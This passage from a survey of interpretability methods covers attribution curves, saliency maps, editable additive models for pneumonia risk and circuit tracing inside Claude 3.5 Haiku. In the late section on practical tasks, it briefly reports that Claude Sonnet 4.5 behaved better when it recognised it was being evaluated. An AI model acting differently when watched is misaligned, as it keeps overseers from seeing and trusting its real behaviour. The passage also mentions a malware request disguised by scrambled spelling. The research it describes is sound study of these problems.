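Accumulated local effects avoid most of these unrealistic combinations by making only small changes. The analyst divides the range of tidal volumes into intervals, such as 0.3 to 0.4 litres, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6. For each patient in the first interval, the analyst runs the model with the volume set to 0.3 and then to 0.4, keeps the other features unchanged, and records the difference in predicted risk. The average difference is the local effect for that interval. The same steps give the effects for the other intervals.

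Suppose the local effects are −3, −2 and −1 percentage points. Adding them up from the left gives 0 at 0.3 litres, −3 at 0.4, −5 at 0.5 and −6 at 0.6. The analyst then shifts the curve so that its average over all patients is zero. If the average was −4, the final values are +4, +1, −1 and −2. The calculation changed no patient's volume by more than a tenth of a litre, so it never gave a small child the breath volume of a large adult. But each interval contains different patients, so the curve does not show what would happen to one patient whose volume rose from 0.3 to 0.6 litres.

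Neither kind of curve shows the effect of a treatment. In the Prescience data, predicted risk rose when patients received air with less than 40 per cent oxygen, but it also rose at high oxygen levels. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that differences between patients could explain the rise at high levels. For example, doctors may give more oxygen to patients who are already in trouble.

### Heat maps for images and text

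An image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so a list of scores would be too long to read. Software instead colours each pixel by its score to make a heat map. Gradient methods calculate how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients averages these gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual picture, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the network, one layer at a time, to the pixels.

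In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the heat maps again. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were random, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

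Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, and later experiments have tested whether heat maps can reveal a specific fault. In a well-known example from 2019, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to recognise horses partly by the watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this kind of inference with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In another, half of each group had the watermark, so it didn't help to tell the animals apart. A third version had no watermarks.

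The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues applied five heat-map methods to all the networks and compared the importance of the watermarked area with the average for the whole picture. The area scored highly whenever a watermark was present, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The presence of a watermark explained at least 45 per cent of the variation in the scores, while the type of training data explained at most 3 per cent. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

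The maps may have been right. Networks trained without watermarks also did worse on the first version's pictures, with an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.90, so an unfamiliar watermark probably affected their predictions. But a developer could not tell from the maps which networks had learned the shortcut. Comparing accuracy on pictures with and without the misleading pattern clearly showed which ones had.

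For text, the heat map colours words. One way to score a word is to remove it and measure the change in the output, but the remaining text may be ungrammatical. Deleting the word can also give a different result from replacing it with a blank or a neutral word. Interactions between words make the colours harder to interpret. Suppose a sentiment model gives −1 to "bad", +0.5 to "not bad", and 0 to "not" or an empty text. The Shapley values for "not bad" are +0.75 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". A reader might conclude that the model treats "not" as a positive word, although "not" alone scores 0.

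Some heat maps for text show attention weights, numbers inside a language model that determine how much it draws on each word when processing another. Wang and colleagues caution against reading these weights as importance scores, citing experiments by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention weights produced the same predictions.

### Disagreement between methods and the impossibility theorem

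Different attribution methods often give different results for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. Researchers would use it to state the assumptions behind the scores, including what a missing feature means, what reference they used and how they altered the input. These details would let a reader see why two explanations differ, but not which one suits the reader's purpose.

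Reporting the assumptions cannot remove a more basic limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are complete and linear, like the Shapley values in the loan example. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the reference prediction, and linear means that adding two models together also adds their scores.

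Suppose a model predicts hypoxaemia from a single feature, the oxygen level in the patient's air supply. The patient's predicted risk is 30 and the average is 20, so a complete method must give oxygen a score of +10. If the doctor raised the oxygen level slightly, the predicted risk might fall or rise, because a flexible model can do either while keeping the same prediction for this patient and the same average. The score is +10 in both cases, so the doctor cannot learn from it which would happen. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because they can be sums of such single-feature models.

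The theorem requires a fairly flexible class of models, and neural networks easily qualify. It describes the worst case, so the scores can still be informative for some trained models. In a linear model, for example, a reader can work out the direction of the effect from the score and the patient's value. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both properties.

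Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then, where possible, querying the model directly. If an anaesthetist wants to know how a slightly larger tidal volume would affect the predicted risk, a program can increase that value, keep the others fixed and run the model again. This answers the question without an attribution score, although the result describes the model and not the patient's body.

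In a related check on Prescience, Lundberg and colleagues replaced one group of features at a time with values from other patients and compared the average change in the output with the Shapley values. The two matched closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92) and somewhat less closely for the oxygen level in the air supply (R² = 0.81). For these two measurements, the Shapley values were therefore a good guide to how the prediction differed from one made with typical values. The check did not cover the small adjustments doctors normally make during an operation.

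## Readable model internals: predicting death from pneumonia

Unlike Prescience, a transparent model doesn't need a separate procedure to explain its predictions. One widely studied transparent model for tabular medical data consists of one curve for each feature. Its best-known use is in a study of deaths from pneumonia.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) begins with a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log odds of death.

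The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but anyone could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, yet they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble earlier and reach a doctor sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

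The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they were more worried about similar faults that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received faster care, which could have led the networks to rate them as low risk too. The researchers therefore used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single negative weight that the researchers could change to zero or a positive number.

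The pattern is a fault only for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer could forecast deaths under existing care more accurately by keeping it in the model.

### An additive model with pairs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a generalized additive model. Like logistic regression, it adds up a contribution from each feature, but the contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Their version also has terms for pairs of features:

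log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for features i and j together, which can be drawn as a heat map.

The training program builds the curves by gradient boosting, as in Prescience, except that each tree uses only one feature and adds to that feature's curve. The program cycles through the features many times. It then searches the remaining errors for patterns that depend on two features at once and ranks the possible pairs. Of the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features, the model includes 10, based on tests on held-out data. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread among the 100 versions to calculate error bars for the curves.

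The last step shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so positive values mean above-average risk. In this data set 10.86 per cent of patients died, which corresponds to baseline log odds of about −2.1. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If all other terms are zero, the predicted risk is about 9 per cent for a patient under 50 and 15 per cent for an 86-year-old. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 to the log odds, which raises the 86-year-old's risk to 32 per cent or more.

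The data covered 14,199 patients, with features including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

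The differences are small. In the 1990s the neural networks had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this data set, so the additive model roughly matched the networks that the researchers had been afraid to use. Much of its advantage over logistic regression came from the shapes of its curves. For the regression, doctors had divided each continuous feature into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When the additive model had to use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

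### Reading the curves

The age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then steeply until about 90. This mostly agrees with what a doctor would expect. The curve also jumps slightly at 67, which Caruana and colleagues suggest could reflect retirement and the accompanying changes in activity and health insurance. Another jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it could be an artefact. The risk appears to drop above 100, but the data contain very few patients of that age and the error bars are wide, so the model has probably overfitted to chance patterns.

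The asthma term is negative, as it was in the rule learner's results. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are also negative, probably for the same reason, since these patients may also get earlier and more intensive care. Nobody in the 1990s had recognised these two patterns, so the fear of further hidden faults was justified.

The heart-rate curve revealed a problem with the records. It shows high risk at 10 to 30 beats per minute and at 125 to 200, but is nearly flat between 40 and 120, where no patient had a recorded rate. The records apparently treated all rates in this range as normal and coded them as 0, the same code used for missing measurements. Of all patients, 91 per cent had a 0. If a hospital entered a true reading of 80, the model would use a part of the curve that is not based on any patient data.

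The pair terms are harder to read. In the term for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer. Among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest, possibly because they have had cancer since childhood and doctors could not cure it.

### Repairing a curve

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma term. A person can set it to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Since every curve averages zero, removing one doesn't change the average score.

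The data cannot show which repair is right, because they record how asthmatics fared with intensive care, not how they would have fared at home. Accuracy on the test patients cannot show this either, because the asthmatics among them received the same care.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale et al., 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for making such edits. The user flattens, smooths or drags part of a curve and immediately sees the effect on accuracy. A physician and several researchers used it on a model of the same pneumonia data. They set the asthma term to zero, smoothed the jump at age 86, and raised the curve above age 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit for the oldest patients lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, a disproportionate number of them women, and changed two correct predictions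 of survival to incorrect predictions of death.

Such edits also depend on the editor's priorities. In a model of sepsis in children, the physician raised the scores for very low blood pressure because a missed case would be worse than a false alarm, even though many of those readings were probably errors. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay. Two raised that part of the curve, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another was uncomfortable with the change and wanted to ask a finance expert first.

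Deleting the asthma column and retraining may not remove asthma's effect, because correlated features can take it over. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, which lowers their score by 0.3, and that 100 patients wheeze, 90 of whom have asthma. Without the asthma column, the wheezing patients still score 0.27 below the rest on average, and a retrained model would attribute nearly all of this difference to wheezing, where it would look less suspicious. Caruana therefore advises keeping such features during training and editing their terms afterwards.

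Editing can also leave part of an effect in place. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an additive model on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. With a single threshold for everyone, it found 75 per cent of the affected women and 89 per cent of the affected men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five training runs. Setting the sex curve and every pair term involving sex to zero reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and the researchers attribute the remainder to features correlated with sex. Adding separate baselines for women and men reduced it further, to 1.0 point.

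Separate thresholds for women and men worked about as well, including for boosted trees, so closing the gap did not require a readable model. The additive model's advantage was that its terms showed how sex affected the predictions, partly in combination with age, general health and smoking.

### How many curves a person can read

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues printed 28 of them. They also trained a model with 4,456 terms on the records of almost 200,000 people to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.78, the same as for boosted trees.

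Since 4,456 graphs are too many to study, the researchers showed the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93 per cent, the four largest terms were the number of hospital stays ever and in the last twelve, six and three months. A stay last month counts in all four, so a reader would have to combine the curves to find the effect of one more stay. The six terms together added 1.5 points, but a prediction of 93 per cent is about 5 points above the baseline, so most of the difference came from terms that weren't shown. With this many terms, the model's internals are mainly useful for producing a feature summary of a single prediction.

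Even short lists of curves can be hard to judge. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked twelve clinicians at a German university hospital to review a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The clinicians saw eight of the model's 68 terms, including four that the researchers had chosen because they contradicted medical knowledge. They correctly judged 83 per cent of yes-or-no statements about the graphs, where guessing would give about 50 per cent, and typically felt certain that they understood the graphs.

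The clinicians hardly agreed on which terms to keep. Their agreement score was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Hegselmann and colleagues think that some clinicians accepted doubtful curves and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only curves that matched their knowledge. Reading a curve correctly was much easier than agreeing on what to do about it. Later experiments directly tested the separate question of whether people make better decisions with a visible model.

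The short list also reduced accuracy. An additive model with all 714 features had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network in an earlier comparison. Hegselmann and colleagues cut the model to 34 features and 34 pair terms so that people could review all of it, and the AUC fell to 0.850. Logistic regression with all 714 features reached 0.848.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

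An additive model's graphs describe exactly how it computes a prediction, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes. They may still describe the patients poorly, because another model can predict equally well with different graphs.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten data sets. The four best types had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. One task was to predict reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida. A tree-based model that improved the most informative feature at each step showed no effect of race, while a model made of splines, which are smooth curves, showed a strong one. Their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743. Despite its flat curve for race, the first model may still have used information about race through correlated features.

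The fitting method also determines which details appear. In data from intensive care, many healthier patients had no measurement of how well oxygen passed into their blood, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Tree-based curves showed a sharp drop in risk at 332, which revealed the filled-in values. The splines could not bend sharply enough to fit this drop and were distorted over a wide range. But trees can also create false jumps. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models produced a jump at 225.

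The pneumonia risk curve jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues argued that the extra detail in their tree-based curves was probably real, because their spline model missed it and was less accurate. But when Chang and colleagues fitted splines to the same data, the AUC was 0.852, compared with 0.853 for the trees, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the curve with the jumps.

Pair terms create a further ambiguity, because even a single model can have several sets of curves. The lender's formula in the loan example was 20 + 10 × job + 10 × savings + 40 × job × history, with no separate term for history. Exactly the same scores come from

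10 + 30 × job + 10 × savings + 20 × history + 40 × (job − 0.5) × (history − 0.5)

where a clean history has a term of its own worth 20 points. Bordt and von Luxburg note that only an additional rule about how to divide a function among its terms can settle which version to show. Two people could otherwise draw different history curves for the same lender and both be right.

### Suitable data and accuracy on tables

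Curves work well for tabular data in which each column is meaningful on its own, such as age or temperature. A reader would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. Curves also work poorly for measurements over time. Hegselmann and colleagues had to reduce 48 hours of readings to a mean and a standard deviation for each measurement, which discarded much of the information.

How much accuracy a readable model loses on suitable tables varies. The broadest evidence comes from a public benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91 per cent of comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the ranking with 99 entries, including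 the explainable boosting machine, a tree-based additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues used.

| Model | Elo | How much lower the best model's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

The last column shows improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than the given model's. The additive model beats random forests, as it did on the pneumonia data, but it now trails boosted trees and is far behind the foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. They can make predictions for a new table by using its rows as examples, without retraining.

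An average over 51 data sets may not hold for any particular one. In the heart-attack survey, Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models after removing two features that were probably consequences of the diagnosis. The additive model's AUC was 0.843, and the best of the ten, a foundation model, reached 0.844. Logistic regression was also close, at 0.841, so these data probably contained little complex structure. The additive model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

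*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance, from an AUC of 0.917 for a black box to 0.900 for an additive model made of splines. It favours the black box in such cases, arguing that explanations computed afterwards recover most of what the additive model would have shown. Bin Tareaf and colleagues are more sceptical. They applied two such methods to their additive model, whose true ranking of features they could read from its terms. The rank correlation between the true ranking and the one from a version of SHAP was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. For LIME, it stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. The two studies measured different things, prediction and feature ranking, and curves can predict well even when the ranking is partly wrong.

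## Internals of a neural network: tracing steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The curves of the pneumonia model are readable because each belongs to a named feature, such as age or temperature. A large language model, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, has billions of unnamed weights, and a person would learn nothing by reading them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method for turning part of a model's computation into a readable diagram. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

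Haiku is a transformer, a network that keeps a long list of numbers for each token and adds to it layer by layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each position with units called neurons. A neuron's activation, or level of activity, depends on a weighted sum of the numbers it receives.

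Many neurons in such a network seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read the network by finding out what each neuron responds to and then following the weights between neurons. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them.

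Suppose a network represents three concepts with two neurons. Text about Texas activates the first neuron, text about basketball activates the second, and French text activates both. A weight of +2 from the first neuron to a later one could matter for Texas, for French or for both, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

Separating the concepts does not fully solve the problem. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that the connections between concepts must also share limited space. Two concepts that never occur together can therefore have a strong connection that contributes nothing useful to the model's behaviour.

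### Training a readable replacement

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few learned features, chosen from a very large set. Training penalises it for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many features at once. In the two-neuron example, activations of 1 and 1 could mean either French, or Texas and basketball together. The second penalty favours French, which needs only one feature. That is a reasonable guess if French text is more common than text about basketball in Texas, but it will sometimes be wrong.

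Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model in 2023 and on the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's series of interpretability papers. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the model, but not how the next layer transforms it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again with only a few learned features active at once, so it can take the layer's place.

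Ameisen and colleagues extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a learned feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ, it computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) × a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the model's activity entering the layer and a(ℓ) lists the strengths of the learned features. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output is ŷ(ℓ), and training adjusts the weights in the matrices W_enc and W_dec. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million learned features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

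Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. They tested how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched in 50 per cent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

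The 50 per cent figure does not apply to Haiku. Haiku's transcoder did worse than the small model's on another measure, the error in reconstructing the MLP outputs, which was 21.7 per cent for Haiku and about 11.5 per cent for the small model.

### Labelling the learned features

Learned features don't come with names, so a researcher labels each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. If the passages all mention Texas, the label might be "Texas". Learned features in the middle layers are harder to label, and Ameisen and colleagues generally found people's labels more reliable than automatic ones.

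Labels based on example texts can be wrong even for arithmetic features. Haiku has a learned feature that responds when it adds two numbers whose final digits are 6 and 9. From the example texts, the researchers first thought the feature represented any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Such a complete check is impossible for a concept like refusal.

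Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe a similar problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Two learned features both responded to "green" in similar texts and made green-related words more likely. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes for colours on web pages, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

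They then collected ten groups of three to five similar learned features and asked a language model to pick the feature in each group that would affect a given answer. Scores ranged from 0 for a perfect result to an average of 0.5 for random ordering. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only example texts that activate each feature, and improved to 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promoted and its connections to later features. The texts that activate a feature are therefore weak evidence of what it does.

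### From learned features to a graph

An attribution graph shows how the learned features lead to one output on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement model for that prompt. They add the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction as an error term. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each position gets information from. The corrected model's output then exactly matches the original model's.

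The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active learned features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The connection from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between the two. This is the same multiplication as in the car-pricing formula. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 1.5, it contributes 3. The contributions to a learned feature add up to its total input, so each connection is an attribution score for a component inside the network.

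Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which together explain about 20 per cent less of the behaviour than the full set. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so researchers group similar learned features by hand, such as several that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

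### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph shows signs of both intermediate steps and a shortcut. In one path, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which activates "say Austin". In another, "capital" activates "say a capital", which also contributes to "say Austin". The shortcut leads to Austin without depending on Texas.

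This account describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of learned features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength.

| Group suppressed | Effect on other groups | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | |
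| Say a capital | | Something other than a capital |

The researchers also swapped the state. They found the learned features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the state is a real intermediate step, because a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. The result doesn't show how much that shortcut normally contributes. Some swaps to places other than US states needed a much stronger intervention.

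Lindsey and colleagues warn that part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Their intervention holds activity in the earlier layers at fixed values, so some effects on other learned features automatically match the graph. They give most weight to changes in the final answer, which don't have this problem.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from the successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does.

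One common cause of failure is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because a learned feature marked B as the right answer, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

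Error terms can also hide the important steps. When a request for malicious software was disguised by scrambled spelling, error terms made up nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused. Graphs can also miss causes that involve inactive features, because they normally include only active learned features. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's learned features for "can't answer", so a graph would leave those features out.

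Another difficulty is that learned features can be very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders tended to produce even narrower features.

The most serious doubt is whether the replacement model follows the same steps as the original. The corrected replacement model always gives the original's output on its prompt, but only because the researchers added whatever was missing, so the match isn't evidence that the steps are the same. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A second test compared one learned feature's influence on another in the graph with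 the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72.

Making the graphs easier to read can reduce their fidelity. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ones trained separately for each layer, using a prompt to name Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. The separate transcoders showed learned features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps into the first layer, which made its graph shorter. If the original model's layers do reinforce each other in this way, the shorter graph does not show it.

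### Place in the classification

An attribution graph combines three types of explanation output. The attention patterns are the model's own internals. The learned features belong to a surrogate trained to imitate each MLP layer, not just the model's final prediction. The features' labels depend on example texts, which are data points.

The imitation may reach the right output by different steps from Claude 3.5 Haiku's, or a researcher may mislabel a learned feature. Neither problem arises with the pneumonia curves, which are the model itself and have named features. Interventions such as the Texas swap test the imitation and the labels together, so a success supports both, but a failure doesn't show which was wrong.

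### Replications

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder that the company trained for GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller language model. The transcoder had 589,824 learned features and matched GPT-2's next token 59 per cent of the time. Goodfire tested it on a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out from the model's neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to choose a year after 1711, and certain neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

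Many of the learned features were readable and clearly related to larger numbers. But several of the most influential ones promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year; one could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. The replication therefore confirmed that the method finds meaningful components, but not that it recovers the known mechanism. The team selected the learned features from a single prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

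Anthropic released tools for open models in May 2025, which made further tests easier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Computing a graph for these models takes between a few seconds and two minutes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators. Its main results held fully on a second version of the original generator but only partly on a generator from a different family. On that generator, edits guided by the graph still destroyed a third of the objects in the pictures.

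### Tests on practical tasks

A description of a network's internals can be readable without being useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later reduced that work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity, and that it learned little from these scores about what the autoencoders were useful for.

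Practical tasks were more informative. Classifiers that use a few learned features generally did not perform better on unfamiliar data than classifiers that use the network's raw activity, although the team had expected them to. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or removing specific knowledge from a model.

Sparse autoencoders also failed to beat a much simpler method in a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved better when it recognised that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this recognition. The most effective method was a steering vector, a fixed change to the network's activity that they calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

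Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether the model can recall facts about a person, and signs that it chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Once researchers know what they are looking for, they can usually do better by collecting examples of it and training a simple classifier. The researchers who reviewed work on attribution graphs for Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers can already answer many important questions about models with the existing tools, though the tools are imperfect.

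### Networks trained with sparse weights

Another option is to train the network so that its weights are readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and was less likely to mix concepts.

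The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do the task when all other components were fixed at their average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy at predicting code.

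The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. That signal determines which type of closing mark the model produces.

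Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers derived the prediction from the model's actual weights, though a graph of a replacement model could have suggested the same test.

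These circuits are model internals in the full sense, although people still have to name the components, and analysing each one took about a day. The main drawback is the computation required. Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

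Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with extra layers that translate activity between the two. The early results were promising, but a sparse model used this way is again a surrogate. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained separately, far more than in ordinary models.

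### The position in late 2026

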